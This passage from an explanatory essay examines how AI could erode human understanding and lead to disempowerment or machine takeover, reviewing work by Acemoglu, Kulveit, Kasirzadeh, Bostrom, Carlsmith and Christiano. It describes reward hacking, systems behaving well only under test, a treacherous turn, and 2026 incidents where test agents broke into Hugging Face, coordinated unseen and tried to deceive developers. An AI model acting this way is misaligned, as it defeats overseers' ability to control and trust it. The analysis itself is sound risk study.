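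Wu and colleagues go further and claim that a healthy system becomes unstable once dependence, u, passes a critical value, but their equations do not support this. With the simple proportional relations used in the simulation, the system has exactly one resting point for any u above zero and always returns to it. As u grows, the resting point gets worse smoothly, with no tipping point. A more complicated version might have one, but someone would have to write it out and derive the threshold.

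The decline itself is also an assumption, because the term −buH in the first equation reduces human capacity when people hand over their thinking to AI. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the model quantitatively. But researchers can test its predictions that greater reliance on AI will reduce the variety of what people write and that AI models trained on this less varied writing will do worse on unfamiliar material.

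### Why fast updating can spread mistakes

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the loop more carefully. Unlike in the knowledge-collapse model, which Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also wrote, nobody in this model loses the will to learn. Each person starts with one independent and equally good piece of evidence about an unknown number. People then repeatedly adjust their estimates towards those of the people they listen to, until they all agree. The best estimate they could reach is the simple average of everyone's original evidence.

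They may miss it even without AI, because some people have more influence than others. An AI aggregator, which summarises what people believe and passes the summary back to them, changes who has that influence. Person i's next estimate is

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) · (weighted average of the estimates around her) + β_i · a(t),

where a(t) is the AI's answer and β_i is how much she relies on it. The AI's answer then changes according to

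a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·m(t).

Here m(t) is the average of people's current estimates, weighted by how much each person contributes to the training data. The AI mostly repeats its previous answer when ρ is close to 1 and follows people's current estimates when ρ is close to 0.

An example with illustrative numbers shows why speed matters. Ten people are estimating the height of a coming flood. Six live in one district, and their initial evidence averages 10 feet. The other four live in a second district, and their evidence averages 20 feet, so the best joint estimate is 14. People in the larger district give 5 per cent of their attention to the smaller one, while those in the smaller district give 20 per cent to the larger. Only the smaller district uses the AI, and its residents give the AI's answer half the weight in their estimates. The AI represents all ten people equally.

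| | Estimate everyone ends up with | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.0 feet | 2.0 |
| Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | 11.5 feet | 2.5 |
| Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) | 12.3 feet | 1.7 |
| Very slow AI (ρ = 0.99) | 13.6 feet | 0.4 |

The AI's first answer is 14 feet, which is exactly right. A fast AI soon replaces it with current opinion, which the larger district dominates. The residents of the smaller district take this as new information and discount their own evidence further, although the AI is only repeating their neighbours' opinions. A slow AI keeps reporting something close to the original average for long enough to pull everyone towards it.

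In this example the AI's designers knew the right training weights, but usually they would not know exactly who listens to whom or who uses the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates slowly enough, a range of training weights improves learning across all the plausible societies designers might face, but if it updates too fast, practically no such range exists. Giving a minority extra weight does not reliably fix this, because in a highly segregated society the feedback can amplify the correction too far.

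The paper also compares one global AI aggregator with several local ones, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local aggregators improve learning in every case the model covers, because a mistake on one topic doesn't spread to others. Replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

These results follow from the model's assumptions, the strongest of which is that no new evidence arrives after the beginning, so an old answer can never be out of date. During an epidemic, when the facts change every week, an AI that updated slowly might do more harm than a fast one. The local aggregators also require somebody to know who is informed about each topic. Still, the model shows a danger that an audit of an AI's accuracy could miss. Each answer might faithfully summarise what people believed at the time, while their shared belief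 moved further from the evidence.

### Where AI could improve public reasoning

Yang and colleagues think AI could also be an unprecedented means of improving how people form beliefs, although they don't expect this to happen by default. Yang's coauthors Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand produced some of the best evidence for that hope. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they had about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered the particular evidence each person found convincing, and most people never meet an expert with the knowledge and patience to do that. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

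Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a model weakens or strengthens these beliefs therefore depends on what its operator tells it to do, and users may have no way of knowing what those instructions are.

Chatbots seem to offer a real but modest benefit for ordinary questions. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did, so using a chatbot need not leave voters worse informed. Chatbots may help most when people would otherwise have no information, for example because they cannot afford a lawyer or cannot read the language the expert advice is written in.

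Automated fact-checking can also mislead people. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. The model correctly identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but people may also check their verdicts less.

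AI can also help people who disagree to understand one another. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system that read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements the whole group might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours this use of AI but warns that a system could produce agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. The paper recommends that people validate what the AI writes, that the AI offer several options, and that its use stay voluntary.

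Provenance records are one proposed defence against fabrication. Under an industry standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Using these records to confirm that a file is genuine is more promising than relying on people to spot fakes, which they do badly. But a record doesn't show whether the content is true, and a real video can lose its record when somebody copies it or uploads it to a website. If people learned to distrust everything without a record, it would be easier to dismiss a witness whose old phone can't attach one.

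Protected archives of human knowledge would help with the feedback loop. The programmer John Graham-Cumming has catalogued collections of text from before ChatGPT. He calls the catalogue "low-background steel", after the steel that physicists sought for sensitive instruments because it was made before nuclear tests contaminated the atmosphere. Gerstgrasser's result suggests that such collections could protect models from collapse. In the flood example, an archive would serve the same purpose as the slow AI by preserving what people had observed before they began to influence one another. It would not contain observations of the next flood, so people would still have to check the river.

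Better tools may also fail to reach the people who need them most. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, observes that people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear to them. But people who already reason badly may not be able to tell which methods are more reliable. A society that could already recognise good evidence would tend to pick AI systems that improved its reasoning, while one that could not might pick the most flattering systems and struggle to discover its mistake.

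## How lost understanding could end in permanent catastrophe

A society that trusts flattering AI systems and cannot discover its mistake is in trouble, but the harm is an existential catastrophe only if it also meets the tests of scope, severity and permanence.

Writers have described four ways a decline in understanding might pass those tests. People might fail to stop a disaster with another cause. They might lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Harms from AI might build up until a modest shock causes society to collapse. Or people might lose the ability to direct their own lives, which on some views would be a catastrophe in itself.

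### Failing to stop another disaster

A pandemic or a nuclear war could do permanent damage even if people understood the world well, but people are less likely to prevent one if they notice warnings late or explain them wrongly. Ord calls such a condition a risk factor because it raises the chance of catastrophe from other causes without being a catastrophe itself. In a footnote to *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) observes that a society less able to respond to challenges would be more exposed to pandemics and nuclear war.

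Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that a threat capable of ending civilisation arises with a probability of 0.5 per cent a year, and that people stop a share *s* of such threats. The chance that at least one gets through in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × (1 − s))¹⁰⁰.

| Share of threats stopped | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance of disaster in a century |
|---|---|---|
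| 99% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22% |
| None | 0.5% | 39% |

If people stop 50 per cent of threats instead of 90 per cent, the chance of disaster in a century rises from about 5 to about 22 per cent, even though threats are no more common. Even a fall from 90 to 80 per cent nearly doubles the risk, because people miss twice as many threats.

Even a temporary decline in understanding could lead to a permanent catastrophe. If people stopped only half of the threats for 20 years and then recovered their old ability, the chance of disaster over the century would rise from about 5 to about 9 per cent. Most disasters are not permanent, however. If one in ten were beyond recovery, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be about 0.5 per cent if people stopped nine threats in ten throughout the century, and 2.5 per cent if they stopped only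 half.

The table holds the share of threats that people miss constant for a hundred years, but people usually learn from failures. The Forest Service changed its training after Mann Gulch, and the power industry changed its rules after the 2003 blackout. Near misses and smaller disasters would presumably prompt similar changes, though a disaster that nobody survived could not. But people can learn from a failure only if investigators can explain it, so a society that was losing this ability would learn less from each warning.

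AI systems may also stop threats that people no longer understand. Suppose AI stops 90 per cent of threats and people catch half of the rest, for a total of 95 per cent, and that this leaves about a 2.5 per cent chance of disaster in a century. If people become unable to catch any threats, that chance doubles to about 5 per cent. But if AI also improves enough to stop 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and people are safer than before despite understanding less.

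This objection is strong for familiar threats, where engineers can measure how often the AI succeeds, but weaker for new ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity's resilience has historically depended on having many different parts that fail for different reasons. If most countries relied on the same few AI models, they could all miss the same threat. Human understanding is most valuable as a backup when the AI faces something unlike its training data, as it probably would with a threat that could end civilisation.

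### How people could lose their influence

People might also lose control of their future without any sudden disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy. Economies, cultures and states have also always needed people to do their work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible reason may matter more. They argue that AI could remove this need through ordinary competition, without any AI system seeking power.

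Most people have money because somebody wants their labour. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A customer can reliably buy coffee because her income gives thousands of strangers a reason to grow, ship and serve it. If AI does most of the work, income will stop going mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce what they want. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may also lose out to a faster competitor that doesn't. Skills could decline even before AI arrives, because firms and workers have little reason to pay for training in a job they expect it to take over. The resulting shortage of trained people then makes AI more likely to take the job.

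Culture has needed people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers reported them, and the stories entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, accepts the general point that culture has had to keep people alive and productive, and that this constraint will disappear if AI makes human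 labour obsolete.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. AI-run surveillance and weapons could also make a revolt hopeless. The comparison with oil states supports the argument only partly, because Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. Institutions that are strong beforehand may therefore survive the change. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their government, and the argument concerns a state that no longer needs its citizens to do either.

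Using one of these institutions to correct another could create new problems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would come to depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes, and companies that profited from replacing workers could do the same. A change in public attitudes could then weaken support for regulation, which would make the companies even richer.

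Lost understanding does not drive this process. A manager might see where it was heading and still replace her staff because her competitors had replaced theirs. But people who can't follow what is happening will find it harder to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe markets that move too fast for human traders, laws so complicated that citizens need AI to interpret them, and reviews that rely on AI to check AI decisions. In such a world, people would struggle to notice that an institution had stopped serving them, and even more to prove it.

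### How bad and how lasting disempowerment would be

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe would be global, but its severity could vary widely. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in extinction. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have almost no say in what the economy or the state does. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls.

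In a forum thread that Kulveit (2025) opened about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He observed that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay that uses the same history as a warning, because the English landowners' wealth did not protect their power during rapid growth. Both uses are fair, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could join the new elite. Humans who lost power to machines might have no similar option.

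Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on the definition. Bostrom's covers the potential of all "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines, so a flourishing civilisation of AI systems might not count as a catastrophe. Many other writers refer instead to humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that any judgement about disempowerment involves a moral decision about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

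Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the catastrophe could be permanent. Past tyrannies still needed people, so the people kept some influence, and a regime that could not meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, a regime could fail its people and survive. This is plausible, but it requires machines that can maintain power stations, mines and chip factories without human help. Until then, a government or company that lets its workers starve will soon be unable to function.

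In *gradual disempowerment*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader reasonably wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The paper explains how people could lose influence, but it does not give a measured case of AI making a government less responsive to its citizens, or estimate how likely the whole process is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption could fail if disempowerment made people poorer or societies less stable, because this might cut off the money and expertise that AI development depends on.

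Another objection is that people could manage the problem if each AI system faithfully did what its user wanted, because they could ask their assistants which policies would leave them powerless and vote against those policies. But many AI systems will work for companies, ministries and armies. An AI that perfectly follows a company's instructions can still add to the problem if the company benefits from replacing people. Good advice would help citizens notice what was happening, but they would need to act while their votes and labour still gave them some influence.

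### Whether competition would protect human skill

Competition might also preserve understanding. A country that let its engineers forget how things work would presumably fall behind one that did not, and other countries would copy the more successful one. This has probably been true for most of history, but it stays true only while human skill improves results enough to justify the effort of maintaining it.

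An organisation that maintains a backup skill may never recover the cost. Suppose that a power company spends 3 per cent of its revenue each year on keeping a trained human crew, and that once in 50 years the crew prevents a failure that would cost the company a full year's revenue. The crew saves the company 2 per cent a year on average, so a company that dismisses it makes more money and will look better run for decades. If the failure would cost customers ten times as much as it costs the company, the crew saves society far more than it costs, but the market will not reward the company for keeping it.

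Governments can correct this by requiring every company to keep a crew, much as regulators require airline pilots to practise for emergencies. Doing this across borders would be harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries which limit AI to protect human influence could fall behind those that don't, so they think such limits will mostly be stopgaps without international agreement. Even so, a country that kept its skills and survived could become valuable to everyone if AI systems failed elsewhere.

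### Damage that builds up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe results from an abrupt and enormous event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem trivial individually but may together do irreversible harm.

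She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of all wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which hampers efforts to restore order, and failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

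In Kasirzadeh's scenario, earlier damage makes the blackout much worse. After the 2003 blackout, engineers could restore power with help from regions that were still working normally. In her scenario there are few such regions, and people may not believe the instructions they receive. As in the arithmetic about threats that get through, weaker understanding leaves people less able to cope with a shock. But here AI causes both the weakness and the shock, and the shock need not be large enough to end civilisation by itself.

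Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good argument that a collapse could spread worldwide, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent. People recovered from the worst of the pandemic's disruption, and the international links that spread the virus also helped them share vaccines. Recovery from a worldwide collapse might be much slower, because nobody outside would be left to send help. But the scenario includes no reason why survivors could never rebuild, even over several centuries.

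She also answers critics who say nobody could predict how so many small harms will combine. She thinks this complexity is realistic, and she calls for monitoring how the harms interact so that regulators can spot a dangerous threshold before society crosses it. But she leaves the location of any threshold to future work, so regulators would not yet know which readings indicate danger.

Bales calls a similar process a "polycrisis" and divides the case for it into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, the second is that their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the third is that the result will be severe enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. To keep the argument separate from the usual takeover story, he assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow,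 and that no AI seeks unlimited resources.

He expects the harms to interact mainly because several of them would weaken a society's general ability to handle later emergencies. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens governments. A series of emergencies could use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Private hospitals and gated communities could protect rich people from the worst effects, so they might not act. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem was.

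From there, Bales sees several paths to permanent harm. A few governments or companies might use AI to gain enormous power and then use it to stay in control. Alternatively, competition might lead people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests, or that maximize measurable targets such as GDP at the expense of human wellbeing. People who wanted to intervene might struggle to find the cause because they had lost the relevant skills and the AI made decisions too quickly. A weakened society would also find it harder to resist a machine takeover.

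Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who examine ways a mission could fail without needing to prove that it will. He also deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits, leaving aside, for example, the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. His paper therefore can't be used to judge how likely a polycrisis is. Bales gives no probabilities, but someone who gave the first claim a 30 per cent chance, and each later claim a 30 per cent chance if the earlier ones were true, would put the whole chain at about 3 per cent (0.3³ = 0.027). Like Kasirzadeh, he explains how the damage would spread more fully than why it would last forever. Power concentration is the exception, because people who hold great power have an obvious motive to block recovery.

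### Loss of autonomy as the catastrophe

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) makes the more radical argument that losing our autonomy to AI would be an existential threat even if the AI acted in humanity's best interests and everyone were comfortable. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. People would have good reason to let it choose their jobs, partners and leaders, because its choices would turn out better. Over time, they would lose the ability to choose for themselves, and Krook believes that nothing can adequately compensate for that loss.

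Krook acknowledges that delegating some decisions to machines saves lives. In an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. But a car designed above all to prevent harm might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party in heavy rain. If AGI became better than people at everything, he sees no obvious place to stop giving up choices in exchange for better results.

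To show that comfort is not enough, he recalls the American slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His account is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that the people under his control are content, but it doesn't show that real contentment under a kind guardian would be worthless, because the slave owners were neither kind nor truthful.

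Krook's other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives one person control over another's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, while she continued to tour and perform. He infers that people who give up their skills and independence could need a long time to recover them. But Spears's conservatorship ended, and she had a judge to appeal to, public support, and skills she had never stopped using. Humanity might have none of these under an AGI, which would make its situation worse than hers. Krook calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable", but he does not show that it would be permanent.

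Whether Krook's future meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe depends mostly on whether people could take decisions back from the AGI. If they could, they would still have most of their potential, even if they seldom used it, just as a patient who lets a doctor choose her treatment has not lost much if she can change doctors. If they could not, the future would be locked in. Someone who values self-government as highly as Krook does could reasonably call this a catastrophe, though someone who cares mainly about welfare might call it a success.

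Krook's scenario is also hard to reconcile with his view that no reward could replace autonomy. By that standard, an AGI that truly served people's interests would protect their autonomy. It might teach them to make decisions, or refuse to make some decisions for them, as a good parent does. The danger is more convincing if the AGI simply does what people ask, because they might give up one small choice after another without ever choosing to give up their autonomy.

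### What would make the loss irreversible

People can usually relearn a lost skill. Humanity worked out farming, medicine and engineering without anyone to teach them, and later generations would have books, recordings and probably AI tutors. Training enough experts might take decades, but that is a short time compared with a permanent loss. Forgetting is therefore very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe unless something also stops people from relearning.

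*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Delegating a great deal to machines does not meet this standard if people can still change the machines' goals and the rules they work under.

Cost could prevent a society from rebuilding lost human expertise. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding would take so much money and staff for so long that no institution could justify it while AI did the work better. The threshold would depend on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated to it, and how widely people have lost their skills.

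An institution with no incentive to rebuild can still do so, and the incentive would return if the AI systems began to fail. If they continued to serve people well, there would be little reason to call the result a catastrophe, unless one agreed with Krook. The cost of rebuilding would cause a lasting disaster mainly if AI systems worked well for the organisations that ran them and badly for everybody else, because those organisations would have no reason to change and nobody else could make them.

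Time is another obstacle. A country can spend 20 years training new engineers if its AI systems keep running in the meantime, but if they stop suddenly, people need water and food within days. A society that could no longer run its farms and power stations by hand might lose a large part of its population before anyone learned how. This would be a global catastrophe, but survivors with access to libraries could eventually rebuild, so it would become existential only if they died out or never recovered. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, a society can get stuck without shared knowledge, but a real survivor who learned which local plants were edible would benefit at once and so have a reason to keep learning.

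Understanding would be much harder to recover if those in power deliberately prevented it. A dictatorship with AI police and no need for human workers could keep people ignorant for as long as it lasted, and AI might help it last far longer than earlier dictatorships. AI systems that had seized power for themselves could do the same. In either case, people might know what had happened to them and still be unable to reverse it.

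People could also fail to recover because they did not realise they had lost anything. *Policy myopia* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution invites citizens to challenge AI decisions, records their objections in a public register, and changes very little. The appearance of accountability then makes it easier to delegate even more. This is a proposed mechanism, and there is no evidence that it has happened on a large scale. A public register could also help journalists show how rarely objections succeed. A better test would be whether an institution can reverse a decision or operate without the AI. A government could have staff run one tax office or one hospital's scheduling without AI for a week each year, and see whether it was getting harder.

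## How machine takeover would work and how it depends on human understanding

The takeover argument concerns AI systems that would actively resist people's efforts to regain control. A capable AI system whose goals conflicted with people's could plan around their attempts to remove it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Similarly, a tax office that cannot run without AI is in trouble, but its software does nothing to stop the staff from relearning their jobs.

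### From useful agent to lost control

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that a machine can in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not automatically have better goals. He also observed that machines with very different goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps. A machine that makes paper clips and one that searches for a cancer cure would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if switched off. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once people can no longer restrain it.

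Much of Bostrom's book concerns a single system that improves very quickly and comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that people could also lose power to many competing AI systems without any one of them dominating. He compared this to the position of chimpanzees, which have no say in the world even though no single person rules it.

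Carlsmith's argument begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can work out how having more power would affect those plans. He expects companies to want such systems because many valuable tasks, like running a factory, require long-term planning.

Developers might then give such a system the wrong goal by rewarding something that only roughly matches what they want. One program that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings, learned to place a robot hand so that it only appeared to the rater to be grasping an object. Ratings work only as long as the rater understands what the system is doing.

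A system could also learn a different goal even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose developers train a program to leave mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The program may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will discover this until it is tested in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. An advanced system might know what its makers wanted and still pursue a different goal.

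Testing might not reveal the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists *situational awareness* as a precondition. A system has situational awareness if it knows it is an AI and can tell training from real use. Such a system could behave well in tests because good results lead to its release.

People could still correct the mistake after releasing the system. Carlsmith thinks this may well happen, because an AI system that sought power would face obstacles. It would need computers and money, and perhaps factories and laboratories, all of which are hard to hide. Governments might respond to early failures with recalls or bans, as some did after nuclear accidents. But a safer system may cost more or do less, which would put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Governments may also fail to stop a danger they know about, as they have with climate change for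 decades.

### Carlsmith's estimate and his later view

In April 2021 Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise, assuming that the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the premises come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
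| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. His total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises. A long chain of premises can also produce an estimate that is too low, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain and a takeover could happen even if one of them were false.

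Carlsmith raised his 5 per cent estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He did not say which numbers he had changed, but being certain of the first two premises would be enough to double the original estimate to about 10 per cent. In November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to his six premises, so it is not a direct update of the earlier estimate. He also wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at an acceptable risk.

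Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are much more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, and so don't know what goals the systems will have. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to have goals that leave no room for people, and to win any conflict. They call for an international halt. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith understands MIRI's leaders to believe that people may have to enhance human intelligence before they can make enough progress on the problem.

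Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Carlsmith mainly about whether people will be able to learn from failure. Carlsmith can imagine a series of worsening incidents that people contain and study. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first failure of a system able to defeat humanity would also be the last, and that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to it. If they are right, good sense-making is essential before the first superintelligence is built, because it will be useless afterwards.

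### "What failure looks like"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that develops in two parts, and more slowly than one that begins with a single machine taking its creators by surprise. He doubted that a catastrophe would begin that way.

In the first part, machines get better at whatever people can measure. Trial and error can fairly easily show how to make Bob vote for Alice. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. AI therefore improves faster at persuading people than at helping them find the truth, and faster at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. Police forces could meet their targets by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and laws could seem to solve problems while making them harder for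 citizens to see.

At first people notice when a measure fails and choose a better one. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair without AI, which also works towards something measurable. People get richer for a while, so experts honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees doing work people have delegated to them. By then people have no other workforce, and the employees could stop them from undoing the change.

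In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Training does not weed them out, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Detecting them requires what Christiano calls an "epistemic advantage", which means that the people or machines checking them must understand the situation better than they do. If AI outthinks people, AI must do the checking, and those systems may start to seek influence too.

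In Christiano's scenario, these systems behave well while people could still recover from their failure. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few of them, which disrupts others, and many stop cooperating at about the same time because they no longer benefit from it. Christiano distinguishes this from the accidents Perrow described because capable systems with their own aims remain afterwards. The takeover could also happen quietly, and military leaders might give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. One early commenter objected that Christiano's mild wording hides the role of force, since the armies that mattered by then would probably consist of robots.

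Part one describes a case between the loss of sense-making and machine takeover. As in a takeover, systems with the wrong goals end up steering society and people can't stop them, but no system has to seek power. It also resembles a loss of sense-making because people can no longer tell what their institutions are doing or correct them, though people need not have become worse at reasoning. A citizen might think as clearly as her grandmother did and still be unable to recognize misleading advice that AI had tested on millions of people.

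Christiano supports both parts with reasoning rather than measurements. He acknowledged that he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and that any precise story of a catastrophe is unlikely. Ordinary experience makes part one easier to believe, because organisations already chase targets at the expense of what the targets were meant to measure. It is harder to show that this would continue until nobody could reverse it.

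### What the 2026 incidents show

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the two risks separately. It classes loss of control as a malfunction and defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It classes risks to human autonomy as systemic risks, alongside effects on jobs, and cites evidence on automation bias and weaker critical thinking. The report came out in February, before the year's most serious incidents. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

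In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. TechSpot lists other incidents in which agents took over a German wiki and tried to deceive real developers into approving malicious code.

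Agents can therefore exceed their authority and cooperate on a large scale without their overseers noticing in time. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents also gained unauthorized access because it helped with a task, which fits one link in the takeover chain. But METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is closer to the program circling in its boat than to an attempt to take power. The incidents do not show that AI systems have lasting ambitions, can survive a determined effort to shut them down, or could run an economy without people. The damage was also far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

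According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Anthropic's August Risk Report rated the risk of a catastrophe from its current models acting against human intentions as low, partly because the company thought they were unlikely to be capable enough. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it used information only up to 15 July. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment research lead at the company, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but as the title indicates, he does not think this settles the matter. In a September 2026 social media post quoted by TechSpot, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He was concerned about future superintelligence and called the risk from current models low.

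People may also learn the wrong lesson from small incidents. Christiano pointed out that if developers are good at stopping minor failures, they may see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a very large one.

### The risks compared

| | Loss of sense-making | Part one of *What failure looks like* | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | People and institutions that delegate too much | Institutions and AI systems pursuing measured targets | One or more AI systems seeking power |
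| **Speed** | Years to generations | Probably years to decades | Possibly days, possibly decades |
| **Visibility** | Low while the automation works | Low, because the measures look good | Perhaps hidden at first; may become obvious too late |
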